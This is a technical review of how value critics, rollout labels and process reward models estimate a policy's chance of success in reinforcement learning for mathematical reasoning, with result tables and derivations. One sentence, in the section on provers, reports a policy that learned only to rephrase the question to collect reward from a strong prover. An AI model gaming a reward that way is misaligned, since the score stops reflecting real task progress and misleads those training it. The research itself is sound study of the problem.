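In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found critics that behaved much like this one. They built the State Value Estimation Benchmark, which scores an estimator by its average absolute distance from reference values based on 20 rollouts. The benchmark includes only problems that the policy solves between 10% and 80% of the time, so an estimator gains less from spotting very easy and very hard problems.

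The team froze a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and trained a critic of the same size on its solutions. Freezing the policy kept the values the critic had to estimate fixed. The test covered about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, the team also followed GRPO in giving all of a problem's prefixes the same estimate, the average reward of 40 solutions to that problem.

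| Estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Group average | 0.164 |
| Critic on new problems, λ = 0.95 | 0.169 |
| Critic on new problems, λ = 1 | 0.161 |
| Critic on its training problems, λ = 0.95 | 0.158 |
| Critic on its training problems, λ = 1 | 0.152 |

On new problems, the critic was about as accurate as the group average. The group average is based on 40 attempts at the same problem, so matching it takes some skill. But when Chen and colleagues subtracted the group average from the critic's predictions, the differences clustered tightly around zero. The critic's predictions depended mostly on the problem and little on the solution. The same pattern appeared in science, general knowledge and programming.

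The team also measured how accurate one, two or three rollouts per prefix would be with a 3-billion-parameter policy. The critic in this table had trained on the same problems.

| Average error | Mathematics with many numbers | General mathematics | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| Critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
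| 1 rollout | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| 2 rollouts | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| 3 rollouts | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

In all five subjects, the critic was more accurate than one rollout and less accurate than two. Chen and colleagues also tested two methods of their own, Hista and Numca, which reuse other solutions to the same problem. Hista was more accurate than the critic in all five subjects, while Numca was more accurate only in the mathematics with many numbers.

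### Predicting the direction of change

A critic's predictions could be too high or too low and still rise and fall with the true values. *TPPO* tests this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by ordinary PPO. At five points in training, the policy generated eight solutions to each of 64 training problems. The team marked nine positions in every solution, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 128 rollouts from each to estimate a reference value. They checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the reference value between neighbouring positions, leaving out pairs with equal reference values.

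The critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one attempt at a problem, the policy wrongly concluded that an equation's only solution was $x = 0$. After this step, the policy's success rate fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

A score below 50% is odd, since guessing would do better. This may be because rises and falls are not equally common. The policy's value changes average zero, but they can consist of many small rises and a few large falls, especially once the policy solves most of its training problems. If 54% of the changes were rises and the critic always predicted a fall, the critic would be right 46% of the time regardless of the content.

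The test is coarse. A tenth of a long solution can contain hundreds of tokens, so a mistake and its correction may both fall between two positions and cancel out.

### Larger critics

If critics simply lacked ability, larger ones should do better. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of training for each size and repeated every run with ten random seeds. The test set contained 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems. They estimated each reference value from 16 rollouts.

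The average error was almost the same at every size, even though the largest critic had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. Results also varied sharply between seeds, which is unusual for a fine-tuned language model. Size may still matter when a critic has to keep up with a changing policy, since Liu and colleagues found that a larger policy needed a larger critic.

Shan and colleagues also tested how well an ordinary critic could choose between candidate continuations of the same solution. It picked the best of two 60% of the time, the best of four 39% and the best of eight 20%. Guessing would give 50%, 25% and 12.5%, so the critic was clearly better than chance, whereas the one Kazemnejad and colleagues tested was not for most of its training. However, Shan and colleagues' candidates were longer, averaging about 120 tokens, while a step in VinePPO may be a single clause,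 and longer passages can differ more in value.

### How much of this is noise in the reference values

The reference values are Monte Carlo estimates too, so a perfect critic would not match them exactly. The table gives their standard deviations.

| Rollouts per reference value | Used by | At a value of 0.5 | At a value of 0.9 | Difference between two references near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Shan and colleagues, critic size | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.177 |
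| 20 | Chen and colleagues | 0.112 | 0.067 | 0.158 |
| 32 | Shan and colleagues, ranking | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.125 |
| 128 | *TPPO* | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.063 |
| 256 | Kazemnejad and colleagues | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.044 |

When the reference value is estimated from 256 rollouts, a perfect critic would fall within 0.05 of it 89% of the time if the true value is 0.5, and 99% of the time if it is 0.9. Noise in the reference values can therefore explain at most about 11 of the 35 percentage points by which the VinePPO critic fell short of 100%, and probably far fewer, since most of the values were near 0 or 1.

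Choosing the best of five steps is more sensitive to noise. If two steps have values near 0.5 that differ by 0.02, 256 rollouts rank them in the wrong order about a third of the time. But VinePPO's estimates did well on the same test with only nine rollouts each, so the candidate steps must often have differed by much more than the noise, and the critic still failed to distinguish them.

Chen and colleagues' reference values are noisier, but their results put a bound on the effect of this noise. A single rollout is either 0 or 1, and its average distance from a value $p$ is $2p(1-p)$. Noise in an independent reference value does not change this average. On the mathematics problems with many numbers, one rollout had an average error of 0.223, so $p(1-p)$ averaged about 0.11. The standard deviation of the reference values was then at most about $\sqrt{0.11/20}$, or 0.075, which would give even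 a perfect critic an average error of up to about 0.06. If the squares of independent errors add, removing this much noise would lower the real critic's error only from 0.159 to about 0.147, and the group average's from 0.175 to about 0.164.

In a test of direction, noise pulls the score towards 50%. If the critic is right with probability $a$, the reference has the right sign with probability $r$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

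$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\left(a - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(r - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Even if the reference were right only 75% of the time, a critic with a true accuracy of 80% would score 65%. A score of 50.3% would mean a true accuracy of 50.7%. Reference errors of this kind can't push a critic's score below 50% unless its true accuracy is below 50%.

Noise in Shan and colleagues' reference values adds at most 0.25/16, or 0.016, to the mean squared error. It adds the same amount for critics of every size, so it cannot have hidden a large improvement. But it probably lowered the critics' ranking scores, because 32 rollouts often fail to identify the better of two similar segments.

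### Adding up changes in log-odds

An ordinary critic makes each prediction separately. If one prediction is a little too high and the next a little too low, these errors can easily hide a small real change between the two positions. *TPPO* proposes a critic that outputs the changes directly and adds them up.

The method rests on Bayes' rule. Let $V_t$ be the probability of success from prefix $s_t$, and let $a_t$ be the next token. After that token, the probabilities of success and failure are

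$$V_{t+1} = V_t\,\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad 1 - V_{t+1} = (1 - V_t)\,\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the shared denominator, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} + \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

The *log-odds* of success is $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$. Each token changes it by an amount that depends on how much more common the token is in successful continuations than in failed ones.

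The same rule applies to whole steps. After step 2 of the worked solution about multiples of 3 and 5, the value is 0.90, so the odds of success are 9 to 1. The policy next miscounts the multiples of 15 in about 3% of the continuations that succeed and 64% of those that fail, a ratio of 1 to 21. Dividing the odds by 21 gives 3 to 7, or a value of 0.30. In log-odds, the miscount subtracts about 3.0, and the recovery in step 4 adds about 3.8.

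TPPO's critic produces one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ at each position and converts the running total into a probability:

$$\hat V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The critic trains only on the final outcome of each solution, with no extra rollouts or step labels. Its loss is cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong predictions more heavily than squared error does. Because the output at position $i$ is included in every later total, its training signal is the sum of the errors $\hat V_t - R$ from position $i$ to the end.

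Bayes' rule does not guarantee that the critic will learn the right changes in log-odds, because any sequence of predictions between 0 and 1, even a completely wrong one, can be written as a running total of such changes. An ordinary critic could in principle produce the same predictions, so the benefit has to come from making good predictions easier to learn.

To test the design alone, the team trained three critics on solutions from the same fixed policy. The right-hand column includes only changes larger than one standard error of the reference difference.

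| Critic | Direction right, all changes | Direction right, larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

The improvement is real but small. During reinforcement learning, the gap between TPPO's critic and the ordinary critic was wider, at 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points over the last four checkpoints, partly because the ordinary critic got worse. At the end, TPPO's critic was correct about 53% of the time.

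The policies improved far more. The next table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Answers per problem in training | PPO | GRPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 34.6% | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 37.5% | 38.5% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 37.4% | – | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 54.0% | – | 64.1% |

On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, TPPO beat PPO by 3.6 points but GRPO by only 0.9.

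### Why the policies improved so much more than the tracking

A critic that gets the direction right 53% of the time hardly seems good enough to raise accuracy by seven to ten points. *TPPO* also reports a measure that looks more impressive, with the sign of the advantage matching the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than with PPO over the last four checkpoints.

However, this measure reveals very little about the critic. The main experiments use $\lambda = 1$, so the advantage is the outcome minus the predicted value. Any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 therefore gives a positive advantage if the solution is correct and a negative one if it is wrong. This sign is right unless all 128 rollouts have the same outcome as the original solution. In that case, the reference advantage is zero, and the scoring counts almost any prediction as a mistake.

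The score therefore depends mostly on how many prefixes still had an uncertain outcome. The number of neighbouring positions with equal reference values roughly indicates how many prefixes had a settled outcome, because these ties mostly occur when the rollouts from both positions all succeed or all fail.

| Training step | Equal neighbours, PPO | Equal neighbours, TPPO | Difference in points | TPPO's gain in advantage sign accuracy, in points |
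|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.5% | 30.6% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 41.3% | 27.5% | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 46.6% | 31.8% | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 52.5% | 32.7% | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 51.4% | 32.4% | 19.0 | 19.4 |

The last two columns are nearly identical, so the reported gain appears to come from the policies. More and more of PPO's prefixes led to the same outcome every time, while outcomes from TPPO's prefixes stayed more varied. This fits with what the team observed during training, when the policy's randomness declined more slowly under TPPO and its updates were smaller. A policy that still varies its solutions has more to learn from, so steadier training may explain much of the improvement.

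The choice of loss also mattered. Giving an ordinary critic a cross-entropy loss barely changed its directional accuracy (50.7% compared with 50.5%), yet it made the trained policy more accurate, so at least part of the improvement didn't require better tracking. The switch also confined the critic's predictions to the range from 0 to 1, which is one of the repairs Qi and colleagues recommend. The PPO baseline lacked this repair and scored below GRPO on both base models, so it was fairly easy to beat. The running total also helped, since TPPO outperformed the ordinary critic with the same loss, but it failed early in training when combined with squared error.

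Better predictions of the level may also have helped by making the updates less noisy. On AIME problems, TPPO's predictions were closer to the reference values than PPO's at every position tested.

Tracking may also have improved in ways that a count of signs doesn't measure, since it treats a fall of 0.01 the same as a fall of 0.99. A critic that learned to recognize a few disastrous steps would score only slightly higher on this count but could improve training a great deal. TPPO still beat PPO when the team set $\lambda$ to 0, which made the predicted changes themselves the weights. Comparing the sizes of predicted and actual changes on the same solutions would test this explanation more directly.

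### Critics that reason before giving a score

Shan and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the failure of larger critics. They argue that judging a partial solution takes a series of reasoning steps, which a critic cannot carry out if it has to answer immediately.

Their argument comes from complexity theory. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. With limited numerical precision, everything it can compute in one pass belongs to $\mathsf{TC}^0$, a class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth. The class $\mathsf{P}$ contains all problems solvable in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps, including steps that depend on one another. Earlier work constructed decision problems whose values are as hard to compute as anything in $\mathsf{P}$. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{P}$ differ, as researchers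 widely assume, no transformer of fixed depth can compute all of these values in one pass. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes this limit because each new token adds another pass.

The argument offers a reason why extra parameters might not help, but it does not prove that this is what limits critics. It concerns exact values in specially constructed problems under the best possible policy, whereas a critic needs only approximate values for one particular language model. The theory also allows longer reasoning for larger problems, while Shan and colleagues' critic writes about 300 tokens, far fewer than the policy may still need to finish its solution. TPPO's critic, which writes no reasoning, improved on an ordinary one, so ordinary critics had not reached the limit of what a single pass can do.

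The *generative critic* keeps the part of the language model that writes text. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, and the policy's size and recent average success rate. Its output discusses how hard the problem is, how capable the policy seems and whether the solution contains errors, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing this number by 10 gives the predicted value. The scale is coarse, so a step that raises the value from 0.50 to 0.53 may not change the score.

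The critic first trains on examples of such reasoning written by GPT-5. It then trains by reinforcement learning on a fixed policy's solutions, where a prediction $\hat v$ receives a reward of $1 - (R - \hat v)^2$. The average reward is highest when the prediction equals the prefix's true value. For a prefix with a value of 0.30, a score of 3 averages a reward of 0.79, while a score of 7 averages 0.63. Finally, the critic and the policy train together.

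Unlike ordinary critics, generative critics became more accurate as they grew, and their results varied less between seeds. They also had lower errors at every size. Their advantage was greatest on unfamiliar problems:

| Test problems | Mean squared error, ordinary critic | Mean squared error, generative critic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (same source as the training problems) | 0.067 | 0.053 |
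| MATH | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.058 | 0.030 |

Giving the critic information about the policy helped only a little. In a separate test, removing that information raised the error on problems from the training source from 0.051 to 0.058, and leaving out the GPT-5 examples raised it to 0.056. Neither change made the critic as inaccurate as an ordinary one, so most of the improvement probably came from the written reasoning and the way the critic learned it.

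The generative critic was also better than the ordinary critic at choosing between continuations. It picked the best of two 71% of the time, the best of four 49% and the best of eight 33%, which are 10 to 13 percentage points higher than the ordinary critic's results. In one example, the policy had to find the point where two curves have parallel tangents. The generative critic gave the solution a value of 0.6 while it was on track and 0.1 after the policy rejected a valid answer, and the critic's written reasoning identified the mistake.

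These better predictions led to a modest improvement in training. Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The policy trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9%, but each step took roughly twice as much computation as PPO. PPO with a pretrained ordinary critic, following Yuan and colleagues, averaged 50.9% over three runs, and GRPO averaged 50.0%. The generative critic had only one run, which beat the ordinary critic's best run by 0.7 points. Most of its lead came from two small exams, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and it scored slightly below the ordinary critic on MATH. Its lead was still growing when training stopped, so a longer run might have shown a larger benefit.

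## Whose success rate is being measured

Rollouts measure the success rate of the model that generates them, called the *sampler*. VinePPO uses the policy itself as the sampler, so its estimates of the policy's value are unbiased. Step labels for process reward models often come from a different sampler, and researchers often treat them as judgments of whether each step is correct. Using a different sampler and treating success rates as correctness both introduce bias that more rollouts cannot remove.

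Let $\mu$ be the sampler and $\pi$ the policy. If a team uses $K$ rollouts from $\mu$ to estimate the value of a prefix under $\pi$, the expected squared error is

$$\big(V^{\mu}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\big)^2 + \frac{V^{\mu}(s)\,(1 - V^{\mu}(s))}{K}$$

In the worked solution about multiples of 3 and 5, the value after the slip in step 3 was 0.30 for the policy and 0.95 for a model that always rechecks its divisions. With that model as the sampler and $K = 8$, the first term (squared bias) is 0.42 and the second (variance) is 0.006. More rollouts would shrink only the second. The estimated advantage is also wrong. If the sampler's value was 0.97 before the slip, it falls by only 0.02, so the policy would barely learn to avoid a step that lowers its own success rate by 0.60.

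Using the policy as the sampler removes this error, but the estimate still doesn't measure correctness.

### Hard and soft labels

*Math-Shepherd* replaced human labels with rollout labels in 2023 and defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each generated 15 solutions to every training problem, and LLemma-7B then generated eight rollouts from every step. Removing duplicates left about 440,000 labeled solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems.

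Math-Shepherd trained its process reward model on hard labels (1 if any rollout succeeds, 0 otherwise) because an ordinary language model can learn to predict them by outputting one of two special tokens. Soft labels (the fraction of rollouts that succeed) worked about equally well. Using the model's scores as step-by-step rewards in PPO raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. Rewarding whole solutions raised it to 31.3%, so the step labels were useful for training whether or not they measured correctness.

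With eight rollouts per step, a step gets the hard label "right" if at least one rollout succeeds and "wrong" if all fail. This label can be wrong about the step's correctness in two ways. If the step is correct but the problem is hard, a weak sampler might succeed from it only 5% of the time. All eight rollouts then fail with probability $0.95^8$, so the label is "wrong" about 66% of the time. If the step is false but a stronger sampler recovers from it 20% of the time, at least one rollout succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, so the label is "right" about 83% of the time.

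| Rollouts per step | Chance of rejecting the correct step | Chance of accepting the false step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% |
| 4 | 81% | 59% |
| 8 | 66% | 83% |
| 32 | 19% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 4% | over 99.9% |

With more rollouts, the correct step is less likely to be labeled wrong, but the false step is more likely to be labeled correct. Soft labels avoid this trade-off, but they converge on 0.05 for the correct step and 0.20 for the false one, so the false step ranks higher.

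A stricter threshold does not help either. If a step needs two successes in eight rollouts to count as right, the chance of accepting the false step falls to 50%, but the chance of rejecting the correct one rises to 94%. Zhang and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models, tried every threshold from one-eighth to seven-eighths and found that their process reward models got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend rejecting a step only if all its rollouts fail.

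Even so, a single success is weak evidence. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that also read images, reports that steps with very few successes behave like false steps mislabelled as correct and harm training. The two findings are compatible if such steps are a mixture of hard correct steps and false steps that the sampler happened to repair. In that case, leaving them all out of training would avoid the error of relabelling the correct ones as wrong.

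### How often the labels match human judgment

*Math-Shepherd* checked its labels against 160 steps from GSM8K solutions that the team had marked by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model as the sampler and four rollouts per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. A 13-billion-parameter sampler reached 85%, but the sample is too small for that difference to be meaningful. The hard labels became less accurate with more than four rollouts, which the paper attributes to false steps from which some rollout still reached the correct answer. Soft labels moved closer to the human marks as the number of rollouts grew.

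The sampler affected the soft labels more clearly. Larger samplers and those with better training data produced labels closer to the human ones. When the team removed the test questions from the sampler's training data, its labels became markedly worse. A sampler that was trained on a problem is less likely to fail after a correct step, so training on the test questions can improve the labels without improving the sampler's general ability.

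Rollout labels are less accurate on harder problems. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) compared them with human labels for 30 GSM8K solutions and 56 MATH solutions. The rollout labels were 87.3% accurate on GSM8K and 76.4% on MATH. Steps labelled correct usually were, and most false steps were labelled false, but many correct steps were also labelled false, as one would expect from a sampler that often fails on hard problems. Both samples are small, and steps from the same solution tend to share errors, so differences of a few points mean little.

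Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, ran a larger comparison with seven samplers from the Qwen2.5 family, using PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people marked each step. They also tested an adjustment in which a 7-billion-parameter judge read each successful rollout and counted it as a failure if it had succeeded by correcting the step being evaluated.

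| Sampler | Accuracy of hard labels | Accuracy with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Math, 1.5B | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Math, 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 66.5% | 69.1% |
| Math, 7B | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Math, 7B, instruction-tuned | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| General, 7B, instruction-tuned | 61.0% | 68.2% |
| General, 14B, instruction-tuned | 61.0% | 67.8% |
| General, 32B, instruction-tuned | 63.1% | 66.7% |

The largest sampler was less accurate than the smallest. A stronger model fails less often after correct steps but also repairs more false ones, so it can make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. The correction improved every row, which confirms that repairs cause some of the errors. About a third of the labels were still wrong, partly because the correction can only turn successes into failures, so it cannot fix the label of a correct step from which the sampler never succeeded.

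These accuracies are much lower than the 86% on GSM8K, but the figures are not directly comparable because accuracy also depends on the share of false steps in each test set.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) linked the two errors to the sampler's ability on each problem. They used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error. Four samplers generated eight rollouts from each step, and the team took the first step with no successful rollouts as the predicted error. They also measured how often each sampler solved the problem from scratch.

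When the predicted error came too early, the sampler usually had a low success rate on the problem and could not finish it even when given correct steps. With the stronger Qwen samplers, predictions that came too late were concentrated in problems the sampler usually solved, where it could repair the first mistake and failed only after more had accumulated. With the Llama samplers, late predictions were spread more evenly across problems.

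Ding and colleagues use the success rate on the problem, $V^{\mu}(x)$, to adjust the labels near the predicted error:

$$\min\left(\frac{\hat V^{\mu}(s)}{V^{\mu}(x)},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose the correct step above belongs to a problem that its sampler solves 5% of the time. The adjustment raises the step's label from 0.05 to 1. If the stronger sampler solves the other problem 80% of the time, the false step's label rises only from 0.20 to 0.25, so the correct step now has the higher label. But because the adjustment uses one number per problem, it does not account for a particular mistake being unusually easy to repair. It also becomes unstable when the success rate on the problem is close to zero, so the team labels steps only in problems that the sampler solves fairly often. Together with other training changes, the method raised a process reward model's score on ProcessBench from 19.9 to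 59.1.

Reasoning models that check their own work may make the problem worse. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that their later corrections cause rollouts to mark more false steps as right.

### Training on rollout labels or on judgments

Zhang and colleagues compared the sources of labels more directly. They labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once by asking a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge each step. They trained a process reward model on each set of labels and a third on human labels from PRM800K. The table shows scores on the four parts of ProcessBench, from the easiest problems to the hardest. Each score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for finding the first error in flawed solutions and the other for accepting solutions with no errors.

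| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels gave the best results on grade-school problems and the worst on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on them marked only 41% of the fully correct solutions as correct, compared with 97% for the model trained on the judge's labels. It seems to have learned to mark correct steps in hard problems as wrong too often, because a sampler that often fails on hard problems would give many correct steps low scores. The human labels covered different solutions, so only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the effect of the labels.

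False steps are even harder to find in solutions that reach the right answer, because the answer doesn't reveal the mistake. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. A Qwen model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in 3.8% of them, averaged over the benchmark's four parts, while the same model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

But when Zhang and colleagues used the three process reward models to pick the best of eight answers, the order reversed. The model trained on rollout labels averaged 65.9%, the one trained on the judge's labels 65.3%, and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. The differences are small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. Still, it is unsurprising that labels based on final answers are better for predicting final answers than for finding false steps.

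Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the solutions passed, and training on these gave results on ProcessBench comparable to training on all the judge's labels. Hard and soft labels had performed alike on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better on filtered data. If the target is correctness, a soft label of 0.6 on a correct step is an error, and such errors matter more once filtering has removed the larger ones. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on 1.5 million filtered solutions averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench.

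### The critic's target and its lag

A critic trained on the policy's outcomes estimates the same success rate as the policy's own rollouts. It therefore avoids the mismatch between sampler and policy, but it measures a step's correctness no better than those rollouts do. If the policy usually repairs a certain mistake, an accurate critic will give the step containing that mistake a high value.

The critic also has to keep up with a policy that changes during training. In a simple model of this, each update raises the value of a prefix by $\delta$, and each round of critic training closes a fraction $\beta$ of the gap between prediction and value. When the policy next uses the prediction, the gap settles at

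$$\frac{\delta}{\beta}$$

If the value rises by 0.01 per update and the critic each time closes a tenth of the gap between its prediction and the true value, its predictions stay 0.10 too low. A second round of critic training per update reduces the gap to about 0.05. This may help explain why Hou and colleagues got better results by updating their critic twice as often as the policy.

A lag equal across all prefixes does little harm, because it acts like an error in the baseline. An uneven lag can distort the policy's updates when $\lambda$ is below 1. Suppose the policy has learned to recheck its divisions, but the critic's estimates don't yet reflect this. The critic will still penalize the slip as if the policy failed to recover 70% of the time. The policy also begins to write prefixes that differ from the critic's earlier training data, so the critic has to extrapolate, as Pan and colleagues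 explain for learned rewards in general.

A process reward model that is trained once and then fixed cannot adjust as the policy changes. In *Math-Shepherd*, using the reward model's scores to pick one of 256 answers from Mistral-7B on MATH was more accurate than a majority vote before PPO training (37.3% against 35.1%), but less accurate afterward (41.1% against 42.3%). The team suspects that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved policy. PPO may also have made the scores less informative, because it trained the policy to earn high scores of this kind.

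### GPT-5 as a judge of a smaller model's chances

A strong model that can judge whether a step is correct might also be able to predict whether a weaker model will succeed. Shan and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5 the same prompt as their generative critic, with partial solutions by the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. The prompt gave the policy's size and average success rate, and included an instruction to infer its abilities from the partial solution. The table gives mean squared errors with and without this description of the policy.

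| Predictor | With a description of the policy | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained as a critic | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5 | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, trained to imitate GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same critic, trained further on the policy's outcomes | 0.051 | 0.058 |

An error of 0.129 means that GPT-5's predictions were typically off by about 0.36, compared with 0.23 for the trained critic. GPT-5 is much better at mathematics than an 8-billion-parameter model, but it had not been shown how often this particular model recovers from a mistake or fails after a good start. Training the small critic to imitate GPT-5 made it about as accurate as GPT-5, and only training on actual outcomes made it more accurate than that.

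The description reduced GPT-5's error by 21% and the trained critic's error by 12%. The trained critic had already learned about the policy from outcomes. During reinforcement learning, putting the policy's recent success rate in the prompt can help the critic account for an improvement in the policy before the critic is trained further. This could reduce the critic's lag behind the policy, but the test used a fixed policy, so the results don't show by how much.

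### When a different sampler helps

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that it can be useful for the sampler to differ from the policy. On a very hard problem, the policy fails after almost any step, so its own advantages are all close to zero. A different sampler, which they call a *prover*, may be able to finish from a good step that the policy cannot yet use. They also reject the correctness of steps as the goal, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even false steps on its way to an answer.

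They give step $u$ after prefix $s$ the weight

$$Q^{\pi}(s,u) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,u)$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the policy's chance of success after the step, $A^{\mu}$ is the step's advantage under the prover, and $\alpha$ sets how much the prover counts. Using the policy as its own prover adds nothing on average. Since $Q^{\pi} = V^{\pi} + A^{\pi}$, the weight becomes $V^{\pi} + (1+\alpha)A^{\pi}$. The first term is a baseline and drops out, which leaves the ordinary update multiplied by $1 + \alpha$.

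For other provers, Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. It assumes exact values and a small learning rate, and it depends on two quantities:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{u\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,u)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,u)\,A^{\pi}(s,u)\big]$$

The first is large if the prover's chances vary widely across the steps the policy might write. The second is negative if the steps that raise the prover's chances tend to lower the policy's. A good prover has high variance without too much disagreement between its chances and the policy's.

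The model that always rechecks its divisions has almost no variance. Its chance of success after step 2 is 0.95 with the slip and perhaps 0.97 with the correct count, while the policy's chances are 0.30 and 0.96. The variance depends on the square of the difference between the two chances, so this model's variance is about a thousand times smaller than the policy's. A prover that failed after both versions of step 2 would be equally uninformative. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps with a strong prover's success rate instead of its advantage, the policy learned only to rephrase the question, since the prover could succeed from there anyway.

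A convenient family of provers samples $K$ attempts from the policy and keeps the best one. If such a prover always picks a correct attempt when there is one, it succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - V^{\pi})^K$. This is also the expected value of the hard label from $K$ rollouts of the policy, so the hard label is an unbiased estimate of this prover's success rate even though it is a biased measure of correctness. The next table shows how much the success rates from two steps differ at different values of $K$.

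| Policy's chances after the two steps | Difference, K = 1 | Difference, K = 4 | Difference, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |

Giving a prover more attempts makes it easier to tell steps apart in hard problems but harder in easy ones. In tests of search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy, provers with four attempts worked better than those with two or 32. When Setlur and colleagues varied the model used as the prover instead, the 27-billion-parameter policy did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover.

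The same pattern appeared in a toy task in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five symbols. The team could set the prover's strength exactly. When the policy started at a strength of 5, provers with strengths between 8 and 15 sped up learning, but weaker and stronger ones did not help.

For reinforcement learning on MATH, Setlur and colleagues trained networks to predict the prover's advantages and added these predictions to the outcome reward. The final accuracy of policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters was more than seven percentage points higher than that of policies trained on outcomes alone, and they reached the same accuracy about six times sooner. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, although both soon surpassed it. Training with the prover also kept the solutions more varied. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter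 policy trained with a prover solved more problems than it had before reinforcement learning, while the one trained on outcomes alone solved fewer.

Using the prover biases the update. Suppose the policy's chances of success after either of two candidate steps are 0.60 and 0.50, while the prover's are 0.30 and 0.50. With $\alpha = 1$, the second step gets more weight even though it is worse for the policy. The bias arises because each step receives credit only for its own change in the prover's value. If it also received credit for all later changes, the intermediate values would cancel, leaving the final reward minus a baseline, and the prover would have no effect on the average update. Setlur and colleagues accept some bias to get a signal on problems where the policy's own outcomes provide almost none.

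"Rewarding Progress" describes VinePPO as the special case in which the policy is its own prover, and concludes that its updates are equivalent to those from outcome rewards. The updates are equivalent on average, but VinePPO's main benefit is that its updates are less noisy, which an analysis with exact values cannot show. The paper's experiments did not include VinePPO, so they don't show whether the paper's own method or VinePPO would train a better policy.

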